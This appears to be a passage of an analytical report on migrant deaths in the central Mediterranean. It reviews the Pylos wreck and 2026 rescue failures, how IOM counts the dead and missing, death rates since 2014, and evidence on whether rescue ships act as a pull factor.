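Italy has also prosecuted people who were on the boat. Three men accused over the crossing, among them Khalid Arslan, appealed in a separate case in Catanzaro. CalabriaNews24's *Naufragio di Cutro, ancora un rinvio per il processo d'appello* reports that campaign groups dispute the evidence against them and that a verdict was expected on 11 November 2026. A recording in Radio Radicale's *Processo d'appello Arslan Khalid ed altri (Naufragio di Cutro)* (2026) shows that the court sat that day.

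### Pylos, June 2023

The *Adriana*, a fishing trawler carrying as many as 750 people from eastern Libya towards Italy, sank in the Greek search and rescue region early on 14 June 2023. Only 104 people survived. More than 600 died, according to Alarm Phone.

Italian officials had alerted Greece and Frontex the previous morning. A Frontex plane found the trawler at 12:47 Greek time and watched it for about 15 minutes before leaving to refuel. During the afternoon and evening, two merchant ships gave the passengers supplies. A Greek Coast Guard vessel arrived late in the evening and was beside the trawler when it capsized at about 2 a.m., more than 13 hours after the Frontex sighting.

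The Greek Coast Guard says the people aboard the trawler refused help because they wanted to go on to Italy. The Irish Times (2023) reports that passengers were calling for help while the authorities chose to listen to the captain, a 22-year-old Egyptian who wanted to keep going. A smuggler's captain usually gets paid only when he arrives, so his refusal was poor evidence of what the passengers wanted or whether the trawler was safe.

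Survivors say the coast guard crew capsized the trawler by attaching a rope and pulling. The coast guard denies this. Although the trawler had been under surveillance for many hours, only the survivors and the 13 people on the coast guard vessel witnessed its final moments. Whichever account is true, officials had most of a day to begin taking people off the trawler.

The following month, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Frontex's part in rescues. In her February 2024 decision, she found that Frontex had followed its own rules during the *Adriana* case and had offered the Greek authorities help four times without a reply. Under those rules, it could not go back to the trawler at critical moments without Greek permission. Frontex had sent no mayday because it did not think the danger to life was imminent.

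The Ombudsman objected mainly to the rules themselves. She concluded that Frontex relied so heavily on member states that it could not fully meet its duty to protect fundamental rights. If a country's authorities repeatedly failed in rescues or violated people's rights, she wanted Frontex to consider ending its operations with them or explain publicly why it was staying. She also called for an independent inquiry into deaths in the Mediterranean, because she could investigate only EU bodies, not the Greek Coast Guard.

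Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office had been more direct about Greece, finding in an internal report from December 2023 that the Greek authorities appeared to have declared a rescue operation too late and sent too few suitable vessels. Charities with rescue ships have since told FRA that they increasingly receive Frontex's alerts.

Nine Egyptian survivors were the first people to face trial over the wreck, accused of smuggling and of causing the wreck. A court in Kalamata threw out the case in May 2024 because the trawler had sunk in international waters. A year later, a naval prosecutor in Piraeus charged 17 members of the coast guard. By late 2025 the head of the Greek Coast Guard and three other senior officers were also set to face trial, according to the refugee rights network ECRE.

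### Twenty-seven hours after a mayday

The charity ship *Aurora* searched in vain on the night of 30 March 2026, in a case that had begun much better, with a mayday to every ship in range. In *19 dead after hours without help* (2026), Sea-Watch spokeswoman Giulia Messmer reconstructs the sequence from radio calls, the ship's log and public tracking data.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 21:24 | The Frontex plane Eagle 2 sends a mayday relay for a slow-moving rubber boat with about 70 people, and repeats it at 21:47 |
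| 23:25 | The *Aurora* makes the first of nine radio calls to the plane, all unanswered |
| 31 March, 00:48 | The *Aurora* reaches the reported position and finds no boat |
| 01:40 | A Libyan patrol boat meets the *Aurora* and asks whether its crew has seen any migrants |
| 11:09 | An Italian Air Force plane is about 14 nautical miles from the later rescue site |
| About 19:45 | The Italian patrol boat CP306 leaves Lampedusa at full speed |
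| About 20:40 | An Italian Coast Guard plane begins searching around the rescue site |
| 1 April, 00:23 | CP306 reaches the search area |
| 01:55 | CP306 starts back to Lampedusa |
| 11:01 | CP306 docks with 58 survivors and 19 bodies |

The table describes one continuous failure only if the boat in the mayday was the one CP306 found. In April Messmer asked whether it was. By the summer, Sea-Watch (2026) said its evidence indicated that it was.

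The boat in the mayday was probably the one the survivors had been on. Survivors said 80 people had left Abu Kammash, near the Tunisian border, at dawn on 30 March. The mayday position is roughly 60 nautical miles from there, so the boat would have averaged between three and four knots, which fits a slow rubber boat. Survivors also told Alarm Phone that an aircraft flew over them on the first night and again on the following night. Those times match the Frontex and coast guard flights.

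Wind alone doesn't explain how the boat got from one position to the other. Messmer cites strong northwesterly winds as a possible reason, but they would have pushed a drifting boat southeast, and the rescue site was 36 nautical miles away to the east and slightly north. The boat must have motored some way north or northeast before its engine failed, which is quite plausible because Lampedusa lies in that general direction.

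The Frontex plane may already have left when the *Aurora* made its nine unanswered calls. Sea-Watch accuses the plane's crew of ignoring the ship, but the first call came more than an hour and a half after the second mayday, and Messmer's own account mentions a lack of air support when the *Aurora* arrived. The result was much the same either way, because the *Aurora* got no answer and arrived almost three and a half hours after the first mayday, by which time even a slow boat could have moved ten nautical miles or more. The ship's crew then searched to the north with limited fuel.

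The Libyan crew's question to the *Aurora* suggests that they had no better idea where the boat was. The mayday position was in the Libyan search and rescue region, so Tripoli was formally in charge. Sea-Watch accuses Italy and Malta, and says much less about why the Libyan search apparently ended.

An Italian Coast Guard spokesman, Roberto D'Arrigo, gave a very different account in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026). He said the crew had gone about 80 nautical miles from Lampedusa, into Libya's region, because no other ship or rescue team was there. The waves were more than six or seven metres high, he said, and the journey back took ten hours. Sea-Watch's tracking data largely supports him on the distance and the difficulty, showing that CP306 took more than four and a half hours to get there and about nine to return.

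D'Arrigo's account explains why the rescue was hard on the night of 31 March, but not why it started so late. Someone other than Alarm Phone must have told the coast guard about the boat before CP306 left at 19:45, because Alarm Phone's alert came the next morning, when the patrol boat was already close to port. The Italian Air Force plane had flown nearby more than eight hours before CP306 left, but a rubber boat in high waves would have been hard to spot from 14 nautical miles away, and the only aircraft survivors mentioned came at night. The plane's track does not show that its crew saw anything.

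Accounts also conflict over when the victims died. Alarm Phone first reported that eight people were dead when the rescuers arrived and that 11 died on the way to Lampedusa. ReliefWeb (2026) says early testimony suggested that many had died before the rescue, possibly of hypothermia, and that the circumstances were under investigation. But survivors later said everyone was alive when they boarded the patrol boat. They said the crew made them sit on the open deck without thermal blankets, and that people died there one after another.

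The survivors' account is a serious accusation against CP306's crew, who had gone out in terrible weather when nobody else did. A small patrol boat may not have had sheltered space for 77 people, but the crew knew they were collecting people who had been cold and wet for almost two days, and blankets would have taken up little room. If the survivors are right, both the long wait and the journey back to port contributed to the deaths.

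### A fishing crew gets there first

At least 11 people died in a shipwreck on 7 June 2026 in Malta's search and rescue region, 45 to 50 nautical miles from the island. Sea-Watch's summer factsheet places the wreck south of Malta, while the Maltese military places it to the east. The first rescuers were the crew of a Turkish fishing vessel, the *Tuncay Sagun-2*, who pulled about 48 people out alive.

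Illum's *11-il immigrant jitilfu ħajjithom waqt operazzjoni ta’ salvataġġ fil-Lvant ta’ Malta* gives the Maltese military's version. A fishing vessel reported a boat in difficulty to Malta's maritime traffic service, and several of the boat's passengers fell into the sea while trying to climb aboard the fishing vessel. Malta's rescue centre told that vessel and others nearby to help, and the military sent its own craft. Rescuers saved 53 people and recovered 11 bodies.

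The Italian Coast Guard said Malta asked for its help after the boat capsized, according to AFP's *At least 10 dead in shipwreck off Malta* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News reports that a fishing crew had answered a distress call and found the boat taking on water. In these accounts, the authorities responded to an emergency that a private crew was already handling.

Sea-Watch says Malta knew much earlier. Its plane Seabird 1 arrived at 16:45 UTC, by which time the migrant boat was gone and the survivors were on the fishing vessel. Public flight data suggest that a Maltese aircraft had probably been there at about 10:30 (Messmer 2026, *Was this negligent manslaughter?*). If so, Malta had up to six hours' warning. CP306 had averaged about 17 knots on its way to the March rescue, in much worse weather. At that speed, a patrol boat could have covered 50 nautical miles in three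 hours.

The case against Malta depends heavily on that one flight. In June, Sea-Watch wrote only that the aircraft was "likely on scene". In a later factsheet, it said that Malta, Italy, Frontex and Operation IRINI had all known about the boat and had craft in the area several hours before the rescue. Sea-Watch also argues that the Italian statement acknowledged earlier knowledge of a distress case. But the sentence quoted by AFP says only that Malta's request followed the capsizing of a boat "reported with migrants aboard", and does not specify when the boat was reported.

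Malta could largely settle this by publishing the aircraft's video and the rescue centre's log. Sea-Watch has called for an independent investigation. Its suspicion is reasonable given Malta's record, but the public evidence is weaker than in the March case, where Frontex's mayday proves that it knew a boat was in distress.

### Would a closer ship have saved them?

In the March case, a rescue ship nearby would very probably have saved lives. At CP306's speed, a ship within 20 nautical miles of the mayday position could have arrived in a little over an hour, before the boat had moved far. The passengers had been at sea for less than a day by then, and the survivors' accounts mention no deaths that early. A larger ship with an infirmary, like the one that led Mare Nostrum, could also have treated people on board.

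A state rescue ship might also have saved lives on 7 June, but this is less certain. If the Maltese aircraft did see the boat at 10:30, even a patrol boat sent from Malta could have arrived in time. If the first warning came from the fishing crew, only a ship already close by could have helped. Trained rescuers with fast inflatables can hand out life jackets before they start moving people, which lowers the risk of the accident Malta describes, although people can still die when a crowded boat capsizes.

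In 2011 there were plenty of ships. The survivors say one came close enough for its crew to photograph them, so another warship with the same orders would probably have made no difference. A ship sent specifically to rescue people, as the Italian Navy's were from 2013, would probably have helped.

The two wrecks of 2023 provide little evidence about the effects of withdrawing ships from the waters off Libya. The Cutro boat came from Turkey and sank beside an Italian beach, and Italy had vessels ashore that it did not send. The *Adriana* did leave from Libya, but it sank off Greece with a Greek coast guard vessel next to it. The Italian coast guard needed to treat the Cutro boat as an emergency sooner. The Greek authorities needed to start rescuing people from the *Adriana* in daylight, with the merchant ships on hand and enough life jackets and rafts. Even then, moving up to 750 people off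 an unstable trawler would have been dangerous.

A rescue centre can also order away a ship that is close enough to help. According to Alarm Phone, the merchant ship *Kilburn* left a boat with 75 people aboard on 11 May 2026, on orders from Malta's rescue centre. The captain later told Alarm Phone that he had gone back and would keep watch overnight. The charity ship *Ocean Viking* picked the people up the next morning, after they had reportedly spent five days and four nights at sea.

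Cutro and Pylos do show that planes may have to leave a boat to refuel, a weakness that matters off Libya too. Both times, the Frontex plane had to leave for fuel hours before the wreck. A ship's crew could have stayed and seen the boat's condition change. A long-range drone could also have stayed, but Greece had asked Frontex to send its drone to another boat in danger south of Crete, and it reached the *Adriana*'s last known position only after the trawler had sunk.

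## What do the death figures show?

The recorded figures only partly support the idea that losing the rescue ships made the crossing deadlier. The death rate roughly doubled between 2016 and 2019, the year the EU withdrew Operation Sophia's ships, but it was already rising before they left. It was much lower after Frontex's drone arrived in 2021, mostly for reasons that probably have little to do with the drone. Deaths also became harder to count with fewer ships at sea.

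### How IOM counts the dead

Most published death totals come from the Missing Migrants Project, which the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, began after the shipwrecks of October 2013. IOM staff combine survivor interviews with reports from coast guards, medical examiners, journalists and charities. They count both the dead and the missing. For 2021, IOM (2023) recorded 662 deaths and 891 people missing on the central Mediterranean route.

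The missing are harder to count, because the count depends on someone who knows how many people were on the boat, usually a survivor, a relative, or a volunteer who spoke to the passengers by phone. Searchers never recovered the bodies of nearly 18,000 of the almost 27,000 people on IOM's list for this route since 2014, according to *Non è il Mediterraneo a uccidere, ma la Fortezza Europa* in the Italian newsletter Rotte Migranti (2026).

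If a boat sinks with everyone aboard, there may be nobody to report it. IOM calls these "invisible shipwrecks". IOM's *Migration across the Mediterranean* mentions hundreds of human remains on Libyan shores that match no known wreck. On 14 August 2026, the crew of a charity plane saw 11 badly decomposed bodies in the water, some held up by tyre inner tubes. Nobody knew when their boat had sunk, according to SOS MEDITERRANEE's *11 bodies spotted, two violent interceptions* (2026).

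IOM keeps cases it cannot verify out of its main count. There are now so many that it has started a second list, the project's head, Julia Black, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At least 1,500 people went missing in 2025 in cases that IOM could not confirm, and more than 400 in the first weeks of 2026. These figures may include people on other routes, but the 2025 figure is higher than the official toll for this route that year, which was 1,342.

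The totals also change after publication. IOM's first figure for 2024 was 1,659, according to the Mixed Migration Centre (2025), a research group. IOM later raised it to 1,810, an increase of 9 percent. Death counts for recent months therefore tend to be too low.

### Fewer ships, fewer witnesses

Survivors rescued by a ship can say how many people were aboard their boat, who fell into the water during the night, and whether they saw another boat that never arrived. When the rescue ships left, some of this information was lost.

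Losing witnesses biases the death count downward. Suppose that 100 people a month die on a stretch of sea and passing ships learn of 80 of them. If the ships leave, deaths might rise to 130 while the remaining witnesses report only half of them. The official count would then fall from 80 to 65 even though deaths had risen. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the real effect is, but a flat or falling count is weak evidence that the ships' withdrawal did no harm.

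Aircraft crews can make up for some of the lost information by spotting wrecks and bodies, but they cannot ask survivors how many people are missing.

Information is also missing on land. People who come ashore in Libya may have seen others drown, but in June 2022 UNHCR lost permission to send staff to the landing points that the Libyan Coast Guard controls in Tripoli. According to IOM and UNHCR's *Migrant and refugee movements through the Central Mediterranean sea*, no aid worker was present at an estimated 45 percent of landings in Libya that year and about 30 percent in 2023. Euronews (2026) reports that IOM also blames aid cuts and restrictions on information for making more of the missing "invisible" in 2025.

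### How to calculate the death rate

A total cannot show how dangerous a crossing is, because far more people try in some years than in others. The usual solution is to divide recorded deaths by the number of attempts:

death rate = deaths ÷ (arrivals + interceptions + deaths)

Deaths here include missing people, and interceptions are counted by person, not by boat. UNHCR's *Western and Central Mediterranean situation* reports that in 2022, 87,503 people arrived in Italy or Malta, 52,299 landed back in North Africa, and 1,368 died or went missing. That makes 141,170 attempted crossings and a death rate of 0.97 percent, or about one death in 103 attempts.

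Excluding interceptions from the count leaves 88,871 attempts and raises the death rate to 1.54 percent, or one in 65. The difference was even larger in 2019. *Calculating “Death Rates” in the Context of Migration Journeys*, a briefing from IOM's data centre, GMDAC, gives 4.78 percent for that year with interceptions and 7.82 percent without. A campaigner and a minister can therefore quote very different rates from the same data, and both be accurate.

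It is better to include interceptions when calculating the death rate, because the people Libyan crews caught had also risked the crossing. But this counts someone caught an hour from the beach as having survived a full attempt, so more interceptions close to shore can lower the rate without making the rest of the journey safer.

The rate also measures the risk of a single attempt, so it understates the total risk to the many people who try again after being sent back. At 1 percent per attempt, someone who tries four times has almost a 4 percent chance of dying.

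### The death rate since 2014

In this table, "attempts" includes the people who died. Where interception figures are missing or incomplete, the number of attempts is a minimum, so the death rate based on recorded deaths is a maximum.

| Year | Deaths | Attempts | Death rate | Interceptions included | Change at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,165 | At least 173,000 | At most 1.8% | No | Mare Nostrum ends, 31 October |
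| 2015 | About 3,200 | – | 1.9% | No | Triton expands and Sophia begins |
| 2016 | 4,578 | About 202,000 | 2.3% | Estimated | |
| 2017 | 2,873 | At least 122,000 | At most 2.4% | No | |
| 2018 | 1,279 | About 47,000 | 2.7% | Estimated | Libya declares its rescue region |
| 2019 | About 1,250 | About 26,000 | 4.8% | Yes | Sophia loses its ships, March |
| 2020 | About 1,000 | – | – | – | |
| 2021 | About 1,550 | About 110,000 | 1.4% | Yes | Frontex's Malta drone starts work, May |
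| 2022 | About 1,430 | About 145,600 | 1.0% | Yes | |
| 2023 | About 1,900 | About 214,000 | 0.9% | Yes | |
| 2024 | 1,810 | At least 90,200 | At most 2.0% | Libya only | |
| 2025 | 1,342 | At least 94,800 | At most 1.4% | Libya only | |
| 2026, to October | 1,036 | At least 37,900 | At most 2.7% | Libya only, to July | |

No single series covers all these years. The death figure for 2014 comes from IOM, and the figure of roughly 170,000 arrivals that year comes from Security Praxis, a research blog. UNHCR is the source for both deaths and arrivals from 2016 to 2018. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come mainly from the yearly overviews that IOM and UNHCR publish together. *Italy Sea Arrivals Overview 2025* covers deaths and arrivals in 2024 and 2025, and its arrival figures include people on some boats from outside North Africa.

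A few entries are calculated from other figures. IOM's *Deaths during migration* reports 4,055 deaths across the Mediterranean in 2015, 803 of them on the eastern route. The western route usually accounted for well under a hundred a year at that time, which leaves about 3,200 for the central route. The 2016 and 2018 estimates use IOM's findings that Libyan and Tunisian forces carried out 8 percent of rescue operations in 2016 and took back 49 percent of the people who tried to cross in 2018.

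The table's 2015 rate of one death in 53 crossings comes from IOM's *The Central Mediterranean Route*. Researchers writing on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017) used Frontex's count of crossings and calculated 15.4 deaths per 1,000 attempts for the same year, or one in 65. Small year-to-year changes in the table may therefore not reflect real changes in the risk of dying.

The figure for 2023 is probably too low because it seems to leave out the *Adriana*. IOM and UNHCR's *Migrant and Refugee Movements through the Central Mediterranean Sea in 2023* (2024) puts more than 700 of the route's deaths off Tunisia, more than 680 off Libya and more than 460 off Italy. Those deaths make up nearly all of the 1,900 total, and the remainder is too small to include the 600 or more people who died on the *Adriana* off Greece. UNHCR's own count had already reached 2,235 by September. Counting the *Adriana*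 deaths would bring the 2023 rate to about 1.2 percent.

The main gap in the 2024 data is Tunisia's interceptions, which it stopped publishing in June of that year. Tunisian forces took back about 43,400 people in 2023. If they took back as many in 2024, the death rate was 1.4 percent rather than 2.0 percent, so the apparent jump after 2023 comes mostly from the missing data.

### Did ending Mare Nostrum cost lives?

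*Death by Rescue* (2016), by Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani, argued that the Italian navy's withdrawal made the crossing deadlier. It compared the first months of 2015, after the navy had left, with the same months of 2014. About as many people crossed in both periods, but far more died in 2015. It also argued that the withdrawal left much of the rescue work to merchant crews, who lacked suitable ships and training.

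IOM recorded 60 deaths on the route from January to April 2014. More than ten times as many people died in a single disaster in April 2015, when a crowded boat capsized after colliding with a merchant ship that had come to help. This is the kind of accident Heller and Pezzani had in mind, and a navy crew with fast inflatable boats would have had a better chance of preventing it.

The statistical comparison is weaker than the account of how people died, because its result depends heavily on which months one compares. Early 2014 was unusually safe, but IOM recorded 839 deaths that July and 813 in September, while Mare Nostrum's ships were still at sea. Of the year's 3,165 recorded deaths, 3,089 came in the ten months before the operation ended and 76 in the two months after it. This does not mean that the ships were useless, since more people cross in summer.

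The yearly death rate hardly changed, from at most 1.8 percent in 2014 to 1.9 percent in 2015. These figures are a poor test of the withdrawal because governments sent ships back in spring 2015, and Operation Sophia and several charities joined them. The gap in rescue cover lasted about half a year, and a single wreck accounts for a large part of the deaths in that period. Ending Mare Nostrum probably led to more deaths, but the evidence for this comes more from what happened to particular boats than from the death rate.

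More people died in 2016 than in any other year in the table, even though Triton, Sophia and the charities were all at work off Libya. IOM calculated that one person died for every 23 who tried to cross in the first five months of the year, and one for every 17 in April and May. Security Praxis suggests that the number of people crossing may have outgrown the rescuers' efforts. That could explain the record total and perhaps some of the higher rate, if crews had too many boats to reach at once. Some critics blame the rescue ships for encouraging riskier crossings, which is a separate dispute.

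### Why was 2019 so deadly?

The highest death rate in the table, one death in 21 attempts, coincides with the withdrawal of Sophia's ships. The number of deaths barely changed from 2018, but the number of attempts fell by almost half, so each attempt was much more dangerous.

The withdrawal of Sophia's ships is unlikely to be the whole reason the death rate nearly doubled. Only two ships were left by early 2019, and they may not have been in the right place to rescue people. The death rate had also been rising slowly since 2016.

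The EU's decision of March 2019 came at about the same time as several other changes, including Libya taking over its rescue region in 2018 and Italy closing its ports to charity ships. The Migration Policy Institute's *Criminalization of Search-and-Rescue Operations in the Mediterranean* links the higher death rate to the pressure on charities, but acknowledges that direct causation is hard to establish. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of keeping charity ships in port from the effect of withdrawing naval ships, because both left fewer rescuers at sea. The totals fit the broader claim that the crossing became more dangerous because there were fewer rescuers of any kind. They are weaker evidence for the narrower claim that the EU's decision made it more dangerous.

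Interceptions also affect the death rate, because people caught near the coast count as survivors. Interceptions rose from a small share of rescue operations in 2016 to about half of all attempts in 2018, so the risk to those who got further out in 2018 and 2019 was presumably higher than the overall rate suggests. IOM attributes the rise partly to Italy patrolling a smaller area and partly to the EU and Frontex replacing ships with drones. The first reason is plausible, but Frontex had only begun trial drone flights from Lampedusa in 2018, so drones can hardly have caused an increase that was already complete.

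### Do more flight hours mean fewer deaths?

After the drone began flying from Malta in May 2021, the death rate was at its lowest since 2014, and it stayed low for three years. The only direct test so far does not support the claim that surveillance saves lives, though Frontex could cite these figures as evidence for it.

In *Airborne Complicity*, Border Forensics compares flight hours with the death rate in 2021 and 2022, using the same tracking data as in its work on interceptions. It reports no correlation between the two and treats this as evidence against Frontex's claim that the flights save lives.

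The finding is useful, but it cannot rule out a modest effect. Around 3,000 people died on the route over those two years, many of them in a few large wrecks. If the flights had prevented 100 deaths a year, the total would have been only 6 or 7 percent lower than without them, and a single wreck could obscure a difference of that size. The date of a death is also often uncertain, since a body may drift for weeks before anyone finds it. Aircraft crews may also raise the number of deaths recorded on days with many flight hours, because they spot wrecks.

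If most of the thousands of people a year whom Frontex says it helps to rescue would otherwise have drowned, the flights would be preventing more deaths than are recorded on the route in a typical year, and days with more flying should probably look noticeably safer. The lack of any correlation therefore counts against the idea that thousands of people would have died without the flights. Aircraft may still sometimes save a boat that nobody else had seen, or they may make no difference at all. The lack of correlation also doesn't support the claim that the flights cause deaths.

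### Boats and departure points

A better explanation for the low rates of 2021 to 2023 is that people were leaving from different places. In 2023, about 140,000 of the 212,100 people who tried to cross left from Tunisia, which is much closer to Lampedusa, and 71,500 left from Libya. The drone flew mostly over the Libyan region.

IOM and UNHCR's figures for 2023 allow a rough comparison of Tunisia and Libya. Deaths off Tunisia came to about 0.5 percent of attempted crossings from there, and deaths off Libya to about 1 percent. Even if everyone who died off Italy had left from Tunisia, Tunisia's rate would be only about 0.8 percent. Adding the *Adriana*'s dead raises Libya's rate to about 1.8 percent. That is roughly the rate for the whole route in 2014, when most boats left from Libya, so the crossing from Libya may not have become any safer since then.

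The recorded deaths do not make Tunisia the deadlier starting point in 2023, which seems to conflict with a common explanation for the fall in deaths after 2024. The *Italy Sea Arrivals Overview 2025* attributes that fall mainly to fewer departures from Tunisia, where smugglers used unseaworthy metal boats with "extremely high fatality rates". The boats are certainly dangerous, and according to IOM and UNHCR, people from sub-Saharan Africa often had little choice but to travel in them, while Tunisians usually got wooden or rubber fishing boats that people regard as safer. Perhaps deaths went unrecorded because too few people survived the sinkings to report them, or perhaps the many interceptions near the Tunisian coast made the average attempt look safe. In either case, fewer departures would reduce the total number of deaths.

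### Has 2026 been the deadliest year?

By mid-August 2026, IOM had recorded 872 people dead or missing on the route, 24 percent more than at the same point in 2025, while arrivals in Italy had fallen by 56 percent. SOS Méditerranée, a charity that runs the rescue ship *Ocean Viking*, estimated that roughly one person was dying for every 35 who tried to cross.

SOS Méditerranée says it calculated this rate from UNHCR's count of arrivals, IOM's count of deaths, and IOM's count of people returned to Libya, which ran only to 25 July. It had no figures for Tunisian interceptions. Both gaps make the rate look too high, because they leave people caught by patrols out of the number of attempted crossings. Unrecorded deaths have the opposite effect. The charity mentions the missing interceptions but concludes only that the true rate is probably higher, which may be right but does not follow from the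 figures.

In early April, deaths were more than 150 percent above the previous year, according to IOM's *Over 180 Feared Dead as Mediterranean Death Toll Nears 1,000 in 2026* (2026). By the end of October, the increase had almost disappeared. Ihedigbo (2026) reports IOM's figures for January to April, Associated Press' *Fewer migrants are reaching Europe by sea but more people are dying* (2026) reports those for mid-September, and Rotte Migranti reports those for October.

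| Count up to | Deaths in 2026 | Deaths in 2025 | Change in deaths | Change in arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 765 | About 300 | More than +150% | – |
| 30 April | 821 | About 390 | +111% | −46% |
| 14 August | 872 | 702 | +24% | −56% |
| 15 September | 996 | 844 | +18% | −56% |
| 31 October | 1,036 | 1,026 | +1% | −55% |

SOS Méditerranée's estimate of one death in 35 implies about 30,500 attempted crossings by mid-August. Adding the 7,246 people who reached Italy in September and October, along with the later deaths, brings the rate to about 2.7 percent, or one in 37. Counting any interceptions after July would lower it further. The rate is still high, and probably well above that for 2025.

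Almost four-fifths of 2026's recorded deaths came in the first four months, when one person died for every 10 who arrived, compared with one for every 41 in the same months of 2025. From May to October there was one death for every 85 arrivals, slightly better than one for every 68 a year earlier. IOM may still add deaths to the later months, and these ratios leave out interceptions, but only a large revision would make 2026 a year of steadily worsening danger.

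On the central Mediterranean route, there was one death for every 26 people who reached Italy. Frontex's October update, *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%* (2026), mentions more than 2,000 deaths this year, but that figure is for the whole Mediterranean. Dividing the exact total, 2,045, by the 26,808 people who reached Italy would give one death for every 13 arrivals, which is too high because it includes deaths on other routes. About half of the deaths were on routes to Greece, Spain and elsewhere, including the increasingly busy crossing from eastern Libya to Crete.

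Bad weather is the most likely cause of the high number of deaths at the start of the year. FRA (2026) reports that at least 459 people died or went missing in January after setting out from North Africa, many of them in bad sea conditions. Cyclone Harry hit the region that month. In the following weeks, more than 20 decomposing bodies washed ashore in Italy and Libya, according to the Morning Star. If the higher estimates of the number missing after the storm are right, the official count leaves out most of the missing. IOM also attributes the rise in deaths on several of the world's migration routes partly to war, economic pressure and changing policies, according to Global Issues' *Migrant deaths climb sharply in 2026, new UN data shows* (2026).

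A shift in departure points may have added to the danger. Algeria's share of arrivals in Italy rose from 2 percent in the first ten months of 2025 to 13 percent in 2026, while Libya's fell from 88 to 77 percent. Without a separate death rate for boats from Algeria, it is hard to know how much the shift mattered.

The loss of the European ships cannot explain the jump in deaths in early 2026, because the ships had been gone for years. They were also gone in early 2025, when the ratio of deaths to arrivals was about a quarter as high, and in the summer of 2026, when it was about an eighth as high. Their absence may still have made the storm deadlier. A large naval ship can stay out in seas that force a patrol boat back to harbour, and some of the people who disappeared in January might have lived if such a ship had been nearby. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know where and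 when the boats carrying them sank, and nobody saw most of those sinkings.

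## Do rescue ships cause more people to cross?

Large ships waiting off Libya might save people in the next storm, but they might also encourage more people to set out by making the crossing less dangerous. Politicians call this the "pull factor". Smugglers would also only need boats that can reach the ships rather than Italy, so they could use cheap inflatables with little fuel. With more people at sea in worse boats, the total number of deaths might not fall.

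Critics first used this argument against Mare Nostrum. *Migrants at Sea* (Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2022) quotes Lady Anelay, a British foreign office minister, as saying the operation led to "more tragic and unnecessary deaths". *From “Angels” to “Vice Smugglers”* (Cusumano and Villa, 2020) describes how charities became the target once they were doing much of the rescuing. In February 2017 Fabrice Leggeri, then head of Frontex, told *Die Welt* that European ships off Libya made smugglers more likely to force people onto unseaworthy boats. A month later the EU's migration commissioner, Dimitris Avramopoulos, said rescue missions close to Libya could have "unintended consequences". In September 2019 the interior ministers of five EU countries, including Germany, France and Italy, listed avoiding "new pull factors" among their aims.

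Some politicians went further and accused the charities of working with smugglers. Italy and Malta opened 18 investigations between 2017 and February 2020, and none had proved collusion. But the pull-factor argument doesn't depend on it, because smugglers can follow ships on public tracking websites, and reportedly did so during Mare Nostrum.

### When would more rescue mean more deaths?

Suppose 100,000 people set out in a year and 2 percent of them, or 2,000, die. Rescue ships then cut the death rate to 1.5 percent. If 120,000 people now set out, 1,800 die, fewer than before. If 150,000 set out, 2,250 die, so the total rises even though the crossing is safer for each person. Total deaths would stay the same if departures rose by one-third, to about 133,000.

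In general, total deaths rise only if departures grow by more than the old death rate divided by the new one, minus one.

| Death rate falls from 2% to | Departures must grow by more than |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 300% |

The more rescue ships lower the death rate among people crossing, the more departures have to increase before total deaths rise. But if smugglers switch to boats so unsafe that the death rate doesn't fall, any increase in departures means more deaths.

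Far fewer people set out in 2019 than in 2018, but about as many died, which is close to the break-even case in reverse. Whatever the cause, this shows that fewer departures don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

Total deaths are also an incomplete measure of whether rescue does good. In the example with 150,000 departures, 500 fewer of the original 100,000 people die. Of the 50,000 extra people, 750 die and 49,250 survive. Counting only deaths at sea treats everyone who stays behind as safe, which is a poor assumption for migrants in Libya.

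### The evidence from waves and dinghies

The strongest case that rescue ships are a pull factor comes from Deiana and two other economists, who modelled smuggling as a market. In their model, people differ in how much they want to reach Europe, and each compares the price of a place on a boat with the chance of arriving. A sturdy wooden boat is safer than a dinghy but costs more. Rescue ships raise the chance of arriving on either boat, but they raise it more for the dinghy.

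An example with invented odds illustrates the effect. A place in a dinghy costs $700 and one on a wooden boat $2,100, roughly the prices reported at the time. Without rescue ships, the dinghy has a 50 percent chance of arriving and the wooden boat 90 percent. With rescue ships, the chances rise to 90 and 95 percent.

Someone who values reaching Europe at $1,000 stays home without the ships, because half of $1,000 is less than the fare. With the ships, a dinghy trip is worth $900 to them, so they go. Someone who values reaching Europe at $5,000 takes the wooden boat without the ships but switches to the dinghy with them, because the wooden boat's extra 5 percent chance of arriving is no longer worth $1,400. The ships save that person money, but their chance of arriving is 90 percent either way.

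The effect of rescue ships on crossings is hard to test directly because no one can observe how many people would have crossed without them. The economists used the weather to test it indirectly. Waves are more dangerous for a dinghy than for a fishing boat, so if rescue ships lead smugglers to use dinghies, the number of people crossing each day should depend more on the waves. The economists compared calmer and rougher days within the same week, using Italian police records from May 2013 to October 2017 and wave heights off Tripoli.

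Before Mare Nostrum, waves 10 centimetres higher reduced crossings in sturdy boats by about 9 percent. With rescue ships at sea and everyone in inflatables, the study's coefficients imply that the same increase would reduce crossings by about 40 percent. Deiana and colleagues conclude that rescue led more people to cross, that nearly all of the additional people travelled in inflatables, and that this raised the actual risk of dying. In the version published in 2024, they also conclude that the change in smugglers' behaviour cancelled out the safety benefits of rescue.

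The study gives good evidence that dinghies made departures more dependent on the weather, but weaker evidence that smugglers also sent boats out in worse weather. Waves seemed to deter sturdy boats less once rescue ships were out, but this difference reached even weak statistical significance in only one of the three versions of the main analysis.

The study also doesn't estimate how many extra people crossed or died, the number needed to apply the table above. Its claim about the risk of dying relies on a calculation that a dinghy is at most a tenth as likely to arrive as a sturdy boat. Yet 82 percent of the boats in 2016 were dinghies, according to Italian Coast Guard data, and only about 2 percent of the people who left Libya died. The authors say their ratio describes a risk that can't be observed directly and may differ greatly from the recorded one, but that hardly seems enough to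 explain such a large gap.

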